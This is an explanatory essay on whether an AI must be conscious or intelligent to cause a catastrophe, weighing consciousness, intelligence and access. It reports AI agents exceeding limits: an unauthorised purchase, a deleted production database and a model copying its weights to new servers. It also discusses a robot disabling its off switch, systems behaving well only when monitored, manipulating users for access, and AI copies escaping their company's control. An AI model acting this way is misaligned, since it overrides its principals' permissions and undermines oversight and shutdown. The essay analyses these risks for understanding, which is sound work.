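# Whether AI must be conscious or intelligent to cause a catastrophe, and how far access decides it

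## What consciousness, intelligence and means refer to

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with thinking, such as writing, planning or recognising what is in a picture. Researchers and governments disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe. In the popular version of the worry, a machine becomes conscious and turns on people. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* uses the example of HAL, a sentient computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that runs an interplanetary spaceship and turns on the crew. HAL is conscious, intelligent and in control of the ship, and the film doesn't show which of these makes it dangerous. Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is about which of them would make an AI dangerous.

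Worry about sentient machines is common. In a survey of 1,236 Americans published as *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), 53% rated their concern that robots might become sentient in the top three points of a seven-point scale. Respondents were more concerned about influence on elections, which averaged 5.3 compared with 4.4 for robot sentience.

Many writers on AI risk argue that a dangerous system need not be conscious. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a driverless car, which does the same harm to a person it hits whether or not it feels anything. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* argues that humanlike text is poor evidence of a mind, and that a machine without a mind may still be dangerous.

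The other claim is that a dangerous system need not be intelligent either, if it has the means. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, wrote that his near-term worry was mediocre AI, by which he meant unreliable software with a great many users and wide access to the world. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, software on a par with people in every field.)

People often treat these claims as one, but they have different supporters. The Future of Life Institute thinks the danger depends on intelligence, not consciousness. It fears a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, that is very good at reaching goals people do not share. It is consistent to think that consciousness is irrelevant and that only a highly intelligent machine could threaten a country. Marcus thinks the danger requires neither consciousness nor superintelligence. The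 economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Project Syndicate's *The Real AI Risks* (2024), objects to the focus on catastrophe from AGI. He thinks it treats software as if it were a person and distracts from who controls the technology, what they want from it and which regulations bind them.

### Consciousness, intelligence, understanding and agency

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen distinguishes this from "access consciousness", the availability of information for reasoning and action, which he thinks most recent AI systems trivially have. Access in this sense is unrelated to access to bank accounts or machinery. He also excludes self-reference. A language model, a program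 that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, writes "I" because its training encourages that.

No technique can yet establish whether an AI system is conscious, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether one could be. Integrated Information Theory rules out consciousness in neural networks that run on ordinary chips. Global Workspace Theory, which ties experience to the broadcast of selected information throughout a system, allows it. In *Don’t mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness* (August 2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider found no compelling evidence that today's familiar chatbots are conscious. VanRullen reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers current language models undoubtedly conscious.

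Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, a standard one in AI research, is that it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition concerns results and leaves out experience. It also requires breadth, so a chess program that beats every human at one game but can do nothing else has only slight intelligence by this measure. The program does show that skill can exist without feeling, since hardly anyone supposes that it feels anything. A mouse very probably feels pain, though its ability to plan is far more limited than a human's. Schneider thinks that even a superintelligence might be "experientially empty", and VanRullen argues that danger rises with intelligence and, to a first approximation, not with consciousness.

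Safety researchers mostly avoid the question of whether AI has experiences by defining its abilities through behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, lists the abilities that could help a system escape human control and defines each by observable outputs and their effects. Deception, for example, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. On that definition, a system can deceive people without experiencing anything.

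Understanding is the grasp of what one's words or actions are about, and whether language models have any is disputed. These models learn how words relate to other words. A person knows the word "chocolate" partly in that way too, but has also seen, smelled and eaten chocolate. VanRullen calls this tie between symbols and things "grounding". Some of the philosophers and computer scientists he cites think that relations among words could be enough for real understanding, while others hold that reference to things outside language matters at least as much. The difference between understanding and skill is easier to see outside language models. A chess program protects its king without any notion of what a king or a game is. A dog that runs to the door at the word "walk" has some idea of what the word is about, even though it can't play chess.

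How much understanding matters for harm depends on the task. A system that can send a bank transfer moves the money whether or not it understands what money is. It is less clear that a system with no understanding could accurately predict how a bank's staff will react to a suspicious transfer, though an investigator would still measure the accuracy of its predictions.

Agency is the capacity to act on one's surroundings in pursuit of a goal. A thermostat has a little of it, because it senses the temperature and switches the boiler on and off to keep the room at the setting someone chose, but nobody would credit it with intelligence or understanding. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, with autonomy and causal impact on an environment among its components. Its scale of environments runs from closed simulations, through systems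 whose outputs change the physical world only when a person interprets or acts on them, to systems that handle physical objects directly. The paper also proposes measuring causal impact by "empowerment", a number that rises with a system's potential to change its environment through its actions. Agents that score from 0.33 up to 0.67 count as intermediate, meaning they can make substantial changes and learn from how the environment responds.

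A system can have goals without having a will. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in an essay on how rogue AIs may arise, points out that a system must often form its own subgoals to reach a goal that people gave it. Unlike a thermostat, a program told to raise a shop's revenue has to do this, and some of its subgoals may be ones the shopkeeper never thought of. Most current discussion concerns AI agents in a narrower, practical sense, meaning systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account.

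### Means, access, permission and criticality

Means are everything outside a system that it can use to bring about an effect: channels, credentials, money, machinery, and people who act on its output. The people are easy to overlook. In *The Real Danger Of AI*, the columnist Caitlin Johnstone (2026) relays a CNN report of September 18 about an AI-assisted intelligence report, which wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US military aircraft were apparently already in the air when human intelligence caught the error. The account is second-hand and rests on CNN's unnamed sources. If it is right, the software had no weapons or authority of its own, but its output reached people who had both.

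To describe a system's means more exactly, Bengio and colleagues single out three features of the setting in which people deploy it:

- Criticality is how much depends on the process that the system is connected to. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms rank high.
- Access is the set of resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, cloud computing, conversations with users, or links to other software.
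- Permissions are authorisations to take particular kinds of action: running code, starting a payment, opening an online account, communicating with other systems.

Some authors say "affordances" where others say "access". "Affordance" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, and in his sense it depends partly on who is using the thing. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the word for the environmental resources and opportunities available to an AI system, which is close to plain access. Gibson's sense is still useful, because a system that can write working code can do more with the same internet connection than one that can only fill in forms.

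An AI system can have access without permission, or permission without access. In an example from Stix and colleagues, one system can reach a social media site and read the posts but has no permission to publish, while another has permission to publish but can't use it because it has no connection to the site. In a real case they describe, a user told Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but the agent bought the item. OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions. The agent had no permission to pay, but it had access to a way of paying. Withholding permission only through instructions or training did not remove that access, as a technical block on payments would have.

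Criticality depends on the process and its use, so the name of the organisation can mislead. In another contrast from Stix and colleagues, an AI system that transliterates old documents in a military archive can do little harm there, whereas one inside a targeting system can do a great deal. The same is true of a thermostat, which has very little intelligence. If it fails in a flat, someone has a cold night, but if an identical device fails in the only depot that holds a country's vaccine stock, the stock may spoil.

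This does not show that criticality, access and permissions are enough by themselves for every kind of disaster. Bengio and colleagues use them to explain loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. They say this would also require advanced abilities and a propensity to use them harmfully. The vaccine depot involves no loss of control in that sense, because anyone who noticed in time could have switched the thermostat off.

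### Granted and acquired means

Granted means are those that people give a system. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted an entire production database (the live data a business runs on) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The agent already had access to the database for its work, so it did not have to break in.

Acquired means are those that a system obtains by its own actions. In a laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the experimenters had presented these weights to the model as its own. The experimenters also supplied the opportunity, so the means were not purely acquired. Most real cases will probably be mixed too, with people giving a system some initial access that it uses to gain more.

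Means gained through persuasion are harder to classify, because a person grants them but the system's own behaviour leads the person to do so. Stix and colleagues expect that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into handing over more access or permissions. It makes more sense to count such means as acquired. A system can also use granted means to acquire others. According to Gizmodo, a 2023 UK government paper described a scenario in which people hand critical roles to AI systems, which then actively seek more influence until they control critical infrastructure and it may be too late to stop them.

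Intelligence matters far more for acquired means. A system can misuse a connection it already has because of a fault, which requires no intelligence. To gain a new connection, it has to find a way in, get past identity checks or security, and often avoid notice. These tasks roughly match the abilities described in the *International AI Safety Report* (planning, persuasion, evading oversight). Those who most fear superintelligence emphasize this route. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares such a system to Pizarro, who took the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards, and concludes that superior planning can make up for small resources. The comparison is weaker than it first appears because, by the essay's own account, Pizarro exploited a civil war and populations already weakened by disease. Still, if the conclusion is right, limits on the means people grant would protect much better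 against less intelligent systems than against highly intelligent ones.

### Serious harm, catastrophe and extinction

A deleted database is a serious harm to the company that owned it. Catastrophe is severe harm on a national or global scale from which recovery is possible, and extinction is the death of every human being. Near the upper end of catastrophe is what US law calls global catastrophic risk, defined through events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. "Existential catastrophe" is slightly wider than extinction because it means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which some people might survive. For the lower end of catastrophe, Stix and colleagues, who grade losses of control by severity and by how hard they are to halt, cite a 2011 threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level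 event once economic losses reached $1 billion. The deleted database and the unrequested purchase both fall far below that threshold.

Evidence does not carry over from one level of harm to the next. A program that shut down a national grid for a month might kill many thousands of people, but engineers would still be there to restart it. Extinction would require harm that reached people who never depended on the grid and continued while survivors tried to stop it. A case in which crude software ruined a company is some reason to expect worse where more depends on software, provided the larger process has no better backups than the company had, but it is hardly any reason to expect extinction. When Marcus writes that a system need not be superintelligent to create "serious problems", he is making a claim that is easier to support. He would need a different argument if "serious problems" meant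 the end of humanity.

Philosophical argument can settle which properties a dangerous system would need in principle, and scenario studies can trace the steps a catastrophe would require. The record of simple software shows how much damage programs without intelligence have already done. Deployment data show what people have connected AI systems to, and experiments can isolate the effect of more ability or more access. Incidents show what AI agents have done in real use, so far at a scale well short of catastrophe.

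## Arguments on whether a dangerous system must be conscious

The usual case for thinking that a dangerous AI need not be conscious rests on what it takes to predict harm. It has four steps:

1. A system causes harm through what it does.
2. What it does depends on its program and its situation, including the inputs it receives and the means it has.
3. Someone who knew enough about the program and the situation could predict what the system will do without settling whether it has experiences.
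4. So people can establish that a system is dangerous without establishing that it is conscious.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell supports the third step with a thought experiment, which VanRullen quotes. Someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy the human race. Russell then supposes that running the program will also create a form of machine consciousness, and asks whether this changes the prediction. His answer is "Not at all". The prediction was based on the code, which has not changed.

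*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that people can predict what a bear will probably do without knowing whether bears are conscious. Learning that bears are conscious would change how people ought to treat them, but it might not change the safety advice for campers at all.

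Russell's analyst can tell from the code what a system will do, but nobody can do this with a large neural network, so people have to rely on less precise clues. Consciousness could be one such clue if conscious systems tended to behave differently from unconscious ones.

Step 4 also doesn't establish the stronger claim that an unconscious system could be dangerous. Perhaps every program capable of destroying humanity would also produce experience when it ran. An analyst could still judge each one dangerous without considering consciousness. The stronger claim needs an example of harm without experience. Jim Davies, in *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence* (2016), offers viruses, which have neither consciousness nor intelligence. Viruses show that something unconscious can cause harm, but because they don't plan, they don't show that something could plan against people without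 being conscious.

### Intelligence and consciousness as separate axes

VanRullen's paper (November 2025, revised May 2026) treats intelligence and consciousness as two axes of a chart. The chart includes an animal with modest abilities and a rich inner life, as well as a "zombie", the philosophers' term for a being that may act like a conscious person but experiences nothing. The positions he gives to AI systems illustrate his view and are not measurements. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from neurobiology, psychiatry and the philosophy of mind. Evidence of this kind can show that the two properties vary independently in known cases. It is harder to say whether they still can in a superintelligence, since nobody has one to examine.

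VanRullen separates the risks of consciousness from those of intelligence by imagining a method, like the fairy's wand in *Pinocchio*, that makes an existing AI conscious without changing its intelligence. He calls the result "a conscious dumb AI", with the intelligence of a cockroach or a mouse, or possibly a parrot if the AI were a language model. He finds it hard to see how that could lead to doomsday. He admits that the animal scale is deceptive and that his low rating of current systems is controversial. Even if he has rated them too low, the argument mostly holds, because a more capable system that became conscious would still have only the abilities it had before.

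A system made conscious by VanRullen's imagined wand might use the same abilities differently. By his own definition, existential risk requires a harmful objective as well as the capability to carry it out, and a system that began to feel pain might start to avoid whatever caused it. He stipulates that the wand leaves abilities unchanged, but he gives no comparable reason to think it would leave goals unchanged.

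He concludes that existential risk starts at a certain level of intelligence, probably between AGI and superintelligence, and that consciousness does not directly raise it. His claim is about extinction, and the chart has no axis for access, so it is little help in judging the risk from a mediocre system that runs something critical.

Bengio takes a similar position in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). In a passage that VanRullen quotes, Bengio says it is unclear whether AGI or superintelligence requires consciousness, and that consciousness "will not necessarily matter" for existential risk. He thinks the systems' capabilities and intentions will matter most.

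Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, leave consciousness out of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the online supplement, under the heading *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they give a "best guess" that superintelligence does not require subjective experience. They expect machines to predict and steer the world without it, much as a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs. They also think today's AIs are probably not conscious, though they say they grow less certain of this every year. Neither guess is a premise of the book's argument, which concerns what a system can bring about.

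Some people think that consciousness would make a machine dangerous. *Can Computers overcome Humans?* (2017) argues that a conscious machine would have its own intentions and the power to act on them. It also argues that people could not control the machine, because no algorithm could control how its consciousness emerged. That conclusion doesn't follow. Farmers control cows with fences, although nobody controls how consciousness emerges in a cow. This control fails when an animal is strong enough to break the fence or clever enough to open the gate.

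It is unclear how many people share this intuition. Davies gave no figures but thought it was mainly a worry of laypeople and journalists. He said that in news articles about AI threats, the journalist is almost always the one who mentions consciousness. He suggested that people associate complicated plans with conscious thought and so find it hard to imagine an unconscious machine taking over the world. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found concern about sentient robots among Americans, but this doesn't show that they tie the danger to consciousness, because someone can worry about unfeeling robots too. To find out, a survey would have to ask about conscious and unconscious systems with the same abilities.

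### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought machines would have to be conscious to rise up and kill people by themselves. His 2014 essay for the New York Review of Books, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about machines far more capable than people. Searle concluded that the prospect of such an uprising "is not a real danger".

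Searle's reasons go back to his Chinese room argument of 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering one string of Chinese symbols with another. The answers may read like a native speaker's, but the person understands no Chinese. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle held that running a program cannot by itself give a machine any understanding.

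Ned O'Gorman's *John Searle and the threat of artificial intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) adds a distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, and things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. O'Gorman explains that Searle grouped a machine's computation with money. A chip's electrical changes are as real as a mountain, but they count as calculation only because conscious people treat them that way. Searle also distinguished simulating a thing from duplicating it. An artificial heart pumps blood but a computer model of a heart does not, and by the same reasoning a program that models thinking does not think.

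Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, sympathetically sets out what Searle's view means for AI risk. Animal nervous systems process information and also generate consciousness and emotions such as desire. Engineers have built machines that process information, but none that generate consciousness. On this view, a computer wants nothing and is no more likely than a table to rise up against its owners. Levine anticipates the reply that consciousness will emerge once computers are complex enough. He answers that a mouse feels fear and desire but his laptop does not, so consciousness is probably something other than advanced processing.

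Searle ruled out an unconscious machine that intentionally set out to destroy people on its own. That would take a real malicious motive, and "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He accepted that behaviour is all that matters when a computer flies an aeroplane or wins at chess, and he found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. He also allowed that people might one day build a machine that duplicates the brain, including its consciousness.

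### Whether behaviour is enough for harm

Searle could be wrong about the danger of AI even if he is right about malice. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, Bill Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle was wrong because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. One of his examples was the driverless car, which the Future of Life Institute also used.

Olle Häggström argues in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* that even if Searle's Chinese room argument is granted, it does not rule out a robot uprising. Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function as beliefs and desires, even if it felt nothing. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, with z for zombie. Since the human original could form a new desire,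 such as to wipe out humanity, the duplicate could form the matching z-desire and act on it in the same way. Searle would have to accept this possibility or withdraw his admission.

Häggström's other example is a chess program that adjusts how it values positions by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It might come to value highly certain positions with both rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns, and it would then tend to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to. It would do this even if, as Searle could insist, it has no real desire about rooks. Levine's comparison with a table fails because a table, unlike the program, never develops behavior that its maker did not foresee.

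The chess program is still far from a machine that kills people. It forms a subgoal within a game, but people chose its final goal and it can't act outside the board. Whether another program would form a harmful subgoal depends on its objective, its abilities and what it can access. Häggström argues that Searle's argument gives no reason to think it wouldn't.

A machine could also do harm without anything like malice. MIRI compares such a system to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, just by being better at seizing limited resources. Bostrom's scenarios do not depend on malice or conscious experience. MIRI reports that he took no position on consciousness when defining superintelligence, and that he considered it irrelevant to his book whether a machine's thoughts could truly be about anything.

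In a reply that MIRI quotes, Russell explains more exactly how this could happen. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. People may care about one of those variables. For example, a program that runs a chemical plant might have an objective that counts output and cost but leaves out waste in the river. If more waste allows slightly more output, the program will release more waste, and it needs no feelings about the river or the people downstream to do so.

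Even self-preservation, which seems like an animal motive, can arise from an assigned task. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article for Scientific American, Russell describes a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has an incentive to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. The example assumes that the robot can work out what the switch does and get access to it, but not that the robot feels fear.

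The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed in the same essay, agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know, but he still worried about them. He wrote to The New York Review of Books that the pressing problem, in his view, is "what our environments are gradually enabling them to achieve". He thought that devices "no cleverer than a toaster" were outperforming people at more and more tasks, largely because the world had become friendly to information technology. Searle's published reply was about the nature of information and did not address this point.

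Searle's objection does affect who is to blame. If a machine has no real motives, it makes little sense to hold it responsible for what it does, and the people who built and connected it are responsible instead.

### Empathy and "conscious supremacy"

VanRullen says that risk from AI is, to a first approximation, independent of consciousness, but he describes two possible exceptions. In the first, consciousness makes AI safer, because a conscious system might feel empathy for people and so avoid hurting them, whatever its training rewarded. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who calls computers without the capacity for empathy "sociopaths" and considers giving them consciousness an utmost priority. According to VanRullen, at least two AI companies say they are promoting artificial consciousness partly to reduce existential risk. Davies suggests something similar in passing, noting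 that feeling what another person seems to feel is one of the things that restrain humans from immoral behaviour.

This would work only if machine consciousness were possible and brought empathy with it. VanRullen considers consciousness necessary for empathy but not sufficient, and says a system might also need a human-like body, real or virtual, or an ability to model other minds. The empathy would also have to extend to humans in particular and be strong enough to override the system's other goals. Humans are a discouraging precedent, because they are conscious and mostly capable of empathy but still built nuclear weapons. Empathy could also lead to harm. Davies imagines an AI with the goal of decreasing suffering that tries to eliminate humanity for the good of the rest of life on Earth, and it isn't obvious that feeling that suffering would make such a system more restrained.

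VanRullen's second scenario would raise the risk. He calls it "conscious supremacy", a term he borrows from Ken Mogi, who suggested that some tasks could be radically easier for conscious beings. The analogy is with quantum supremacy, the idea that quantum computers can do things that ordinary ones practically cannot. If advanced intelligence depends on such abilities, enlarging today's models will eventually stop producing gains. In trying to get past that limit, companies racing towards AGI would build consciousness into their systems, deliberately or by accident. The most dangerous systems would then all be conscious, though the danger would still come from their abilities.

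A dangerous system would have to be conscious only if three conditions held. First, consciousness would have to do something useful in the brain. Davies notes that some researchers think it has no function. Others link it to general reasoning, forming concepts or monitoring one's own thinking. Second, there would have to be no unconscious way of doing the same job. This seems the most doubtful condition, because engineers have often found other ways to get results that evolution reached first. Third, the job would have to be essential for the level of intelligence that threatens people. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) accepts that some forms of intelligence may require consciousness, but says that nobody can yet tell which ones, and finds it far from obvious that conscious AI would be better at solving problems.

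The last condition is that machines can be conscious. If the others hold and this one fails, no computer could become intelligent enough to threaten humanity in the way Bostrom describes. Searle's reassurance would then be correct, but he could not defend it this way, because he admitted that a chip might duplicate all of a brain's outward behavior. Cruder systems could still be dangerous, since the argument assumes that unconscious machines can have their abilities.

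Conscious supremacy is hard to test by watching what AI systems learn to do. When a system masters a task that supposedly requires consciousness, one observer will conclude that the task didn't require it and another that the system has become conscious. No existing measurement can show which observer is right.

Similar claims are often about something other than experience. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) mentions unnamed researchers who argue that truly self-aware systems might deceive people or plan far ahead in ways that programmed systems cannot. But the kind of self-awareness that matters here can be behavioural. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes situational awareness as a system's ability to report facts about itself, recognise its circumstances and adjust to them. An unconscious system could have this ability, and could behave well only when it detected that it was being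 monitored. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) conjectures that systems with a high score for "operational consciousness" tend towards self-preservation. The score measures how efficiently a system's internal structure supports its performance. If the conjecture is right, it links self-preservation to compact design but leaves open whether the system feels anything.

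### What people believe about machine consciousness

People's beliefs about whether an AI is conscious can affect how dangerous it is, even where consciousness itself does not. VanRullen names one scenario after the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system. In this scenario, people who wrongly think that an AI is conscious might harm themselves or others for the sake of its supposed interests. According to *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino argued in *Science* in 2025 that this belief could also interfere with making capable systems safe. They recommend building AI that is more like a tool and less like a conscious agent, at least for now. The belief could interfere with safety if, for example, an operator who thinks that switching a system off would kill someone waits too long to do it.

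The opposite mistake is to treat a conscious AI as a mere tool, which VanRullen calls the "I, Robot" scenario. He suggests that an otherwise harmless system might attack humanity because people had mistreated it. This is one of the few proposals in which conscious experience would give the system its motive. But Häggström's argument applies here too, because an unconscious system with the z-version of resentment would act in the same way. The remedies for the two mistakes conflict, because operators who learn to ignore a system's apparent distress will be readier to switch it off but also readier to mistreat it if the distress is real.

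## Arguments on whether a dangerous system must be intelligent

A system might have to be intelligent to cause a catastrophe, even though it needn't be conscious. The argument that it need not be intelligent is that intelligence doesn't change the physical effect of an action. When software opens the gate of a dam, for example, the amount of water that comes through depends on the gate and the reservoir. A crude program controlling that gate could flood a town, which a brilliant program connected to nothing could not do. People can connect any program to anything they own, and they often profit from doing so. If they give an unreliable program control of something that many lives depend on, a fault that nobody corrects in time is enough to cause a catastrophe.

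Supporters of this argument draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude that a dangerous system needs no intelligence at all, others that it needs skill but no understanding, and others that it needs human-level intelligence but no more. Each conclusion requires its own evidence. For example, a program that floods a town because of a bug is not evidence about whether a human-level system could defeat an army.

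### No intelligence at all

The influenza virus of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, although it could not think or plan and nobody gave it the means to do harm. It entered cells, the cells made copies of it, and infected people carried the copies to new places. The virus gained these means through natural selection, whereas an intelligent attacker would gain them by planning. A huge number of variants arose, and those that happened to spread well became common. Trial and error on a large enough scale can therefore produce the means to do harm without intelligence. Software rarely gets its means this way. A computer worm spreads through security holes that its author chose, and worms do not normally mutate into versions that find new ones.

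The doomsday machine, best known from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, is an imaginary device that sets off enough nuclear weapons to kill everyone as soon as its sensors register an attack or an attempt to disarm it. It needs only a rule or two, so it is about as intelligent as a thermostat. If such a machine existed, it could cause extinction, so in principle there is no limit to how dangerous a system can be with no intelligence of its own.

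But the example assumes that people have already done the difficult work of designing the weapons, wiring them to the sensors and removing every way of stopping them, all of which took intelligence. In practice, what matters is how close people come to building such machines, and real accidents are better evidence of that than a thought experiment. The machine also could not work out a response to a way of disarming it that its builders had overlooked.

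### Skill without understanding

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skill that does not depend on understanding. He applied it to evolution, which produces wings without understanding flight, and to computers, which do arithmetic without understanding what a number is. If the same idea applies to dangerous systems, a system needs skill to do certain kinds of harm but does not need to understand what it is doing. For example, a program that is good at finding weaknesses in other software could shut down a hospital's network without understanding what a patient is.

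Floridi (2023) argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that language models can be agents without being intelligent. As in his reply to Searle, he holds that digital systems do not think or understand, and that ChatGPT works on the statistical patterns in a text rather than its meaning. He still counts ChatGPT as a kind of agent because, unlike a sea wave, it can learn to improve its effect on the world. It did so through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results.

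Floridi argues that AI lacks intelligence, by which he means thinking and understanding. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results alone, so by their definition a program that can summarise Dante and draft legislation has some intelligence. Floridi's argument therefore supports the claim that a system can act effectively without understanding, but not the claim that a system with no skill would be dangerous.

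Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disputes both halves of his description. She denies that language models lack intelligence, and she questions whether they are agents, a word she would keep for systems that things can be "up to". Assessing the harm a system could do doesn't require settling this dispute. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, breaks agency into several dimensions, including long-term planning, acting for reasons, and the ability to affect its surroundings directly. A program that runs the valves of a chemical plant might score high on direct effect and close to zero on acting for reasons, and the danger to people living nearby would depend mostly on the direct effect.

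One of Floridi's examples of harm is Google's chatbot Bard, which gave incorrect information in a 2023 demonstration. Google's shares lost over $100 billion in value. Bard could only produce text, and it was investors who sold the shares after reading about the mistake. The size of this paper loss reflected how much depended on the demonstration, since the same wrong answer in a school project would have cost nothing.

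Some of Floridi's evidence is out of date. ChatGPT could not say who Laura's mother's only daughter was, and he took this as a sign that it lacked understanding. Language models have improved greatly since early 2023 and would now solve a puzzle like that. His view doesn't depend on such failures, though. According to Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces a later lecture of his, he still holds that AI systems solve problems and have serious consequences without any understanding or genuine reasoning.

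A lack of understanding could even make a system more dangerous. Floridi calls language models fragile because their performance collapses suddenly when they fail. Philosophy News' *meaning without experience* adds that output resembling intelligent judgment invites misplaced trust, which courts and hospitals may then build into their routines. Neither source offers measurements, but they describe a plausible way for people to come to trust a system too much. It seems reliable until it is given a case unlike those it has handled, and by then a hospital may have stopped checking its work.

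### Human-level systems in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that human-level AI systems could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it afterwards, so whoever trains the first system that can do everything a remote worker can will already have the hardware to run a great many copies. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that this hardware could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

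The AI copies could earn money to pay for more hardware. They could also recruit people to rent servers for them, out of reach of the company that built them. Karnofsky assumes here that the systems would want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate, and asks whether they could succeed.

This argument lowers the level of intelligence a dangerous system needs, but the level is still high. A system that can do any remote worker's job is highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition. Much of the danger comes from the system's resources, however, because a hundred million copies can do things that one copy can't, and the company routinely provides the hardware to run them.

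In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against measuring an AI's capability by counting its copies. Copies may coordinate badly, and they may share weaknesses because they come from the same model. They also need computing power, energy and maintenance, which people can cut off as long as the copies rely on people to provide them.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that a few superhuman systems could quickly take over the world, because powerful technology comes from whole societies. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. But she makes an exception for an entity the size of a society, and several hundred million cooperating copies of an AI system would qualify. Her objection therefore does not apply to Karnofsky's argument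 if the copies would cooperate with one another and keep their servers running.

### A model of expected loss

For systems that cause harm by making mistakes, a simple model shows how means can outweigh ability:

expected loss = error rate × actions before someone stops the system × loss per bad action

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe real systems.

| | Error rate | Actions | Expected errors | Loss per error | Expected loss |
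|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| System B | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |

System B errs a hundred times less often than System A, but each of its errors does a thousand times as much damage, so its expected loss is ten times higher. To be as safe as A, B would have to err only once in a million actions.

B's record could also mislead its operators. If errors are independent, A will make about a hundred of them, and its operators will soon learn that it is error-prone. B has a 37% chance of completing all 100,000 actions without an error, and a 26% chance of making two or more. An operator who saw only the clean record might well give B more to control.

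The model fails when errors are not independent. Suppose that all of B's errors come from one fault, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and would then cause 1,000 errors before anyone could react. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the operator now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion and will otherwise lose nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that organisations using the same AI model may share a fault. Simultaneous failures can also do more harm than the same failures would do separately. If one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital, unless the same software has failed there too.

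Access is also fixed in the model, but a capable system may be able to change its own. Suppose System C errs only once in a million actions and starts with A's modest access. Its expected loss over 100,000 actions is $1,000. If it obtains the passwords to everything B controls, its expected loss rises to $1 million at the same error rate. It might also hide its errors and so take more actions before someone stopped it. If the system is pursuing a harmful goal, its harmful actions are successes rather than errors, and greater skill will produce more of them.

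Even when people decide what a system may control, its access depends partly on its ability. Nobody would knowingly give System A a task where each error costs $10 million, but System B gets that task because it is reliable. A more intelligent system can therefore do more damage, even if it isn't seeking anything, because people trust it with more.

### Access as one condition among several

The model describes expected losses from mistakes but does not show what a system would need in order to cause a catastrophe. The futurist David Wood (2023), in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?*, suggests five conditions:

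- The software can influence what happens in the world, if only by putting psychological pressure on people.
- It has direct or indirect access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm humans.
- It operates in ways that people might fail to understand or anticipate.
- It can anticipate what people might do, and can work out and carry out countermeasures.
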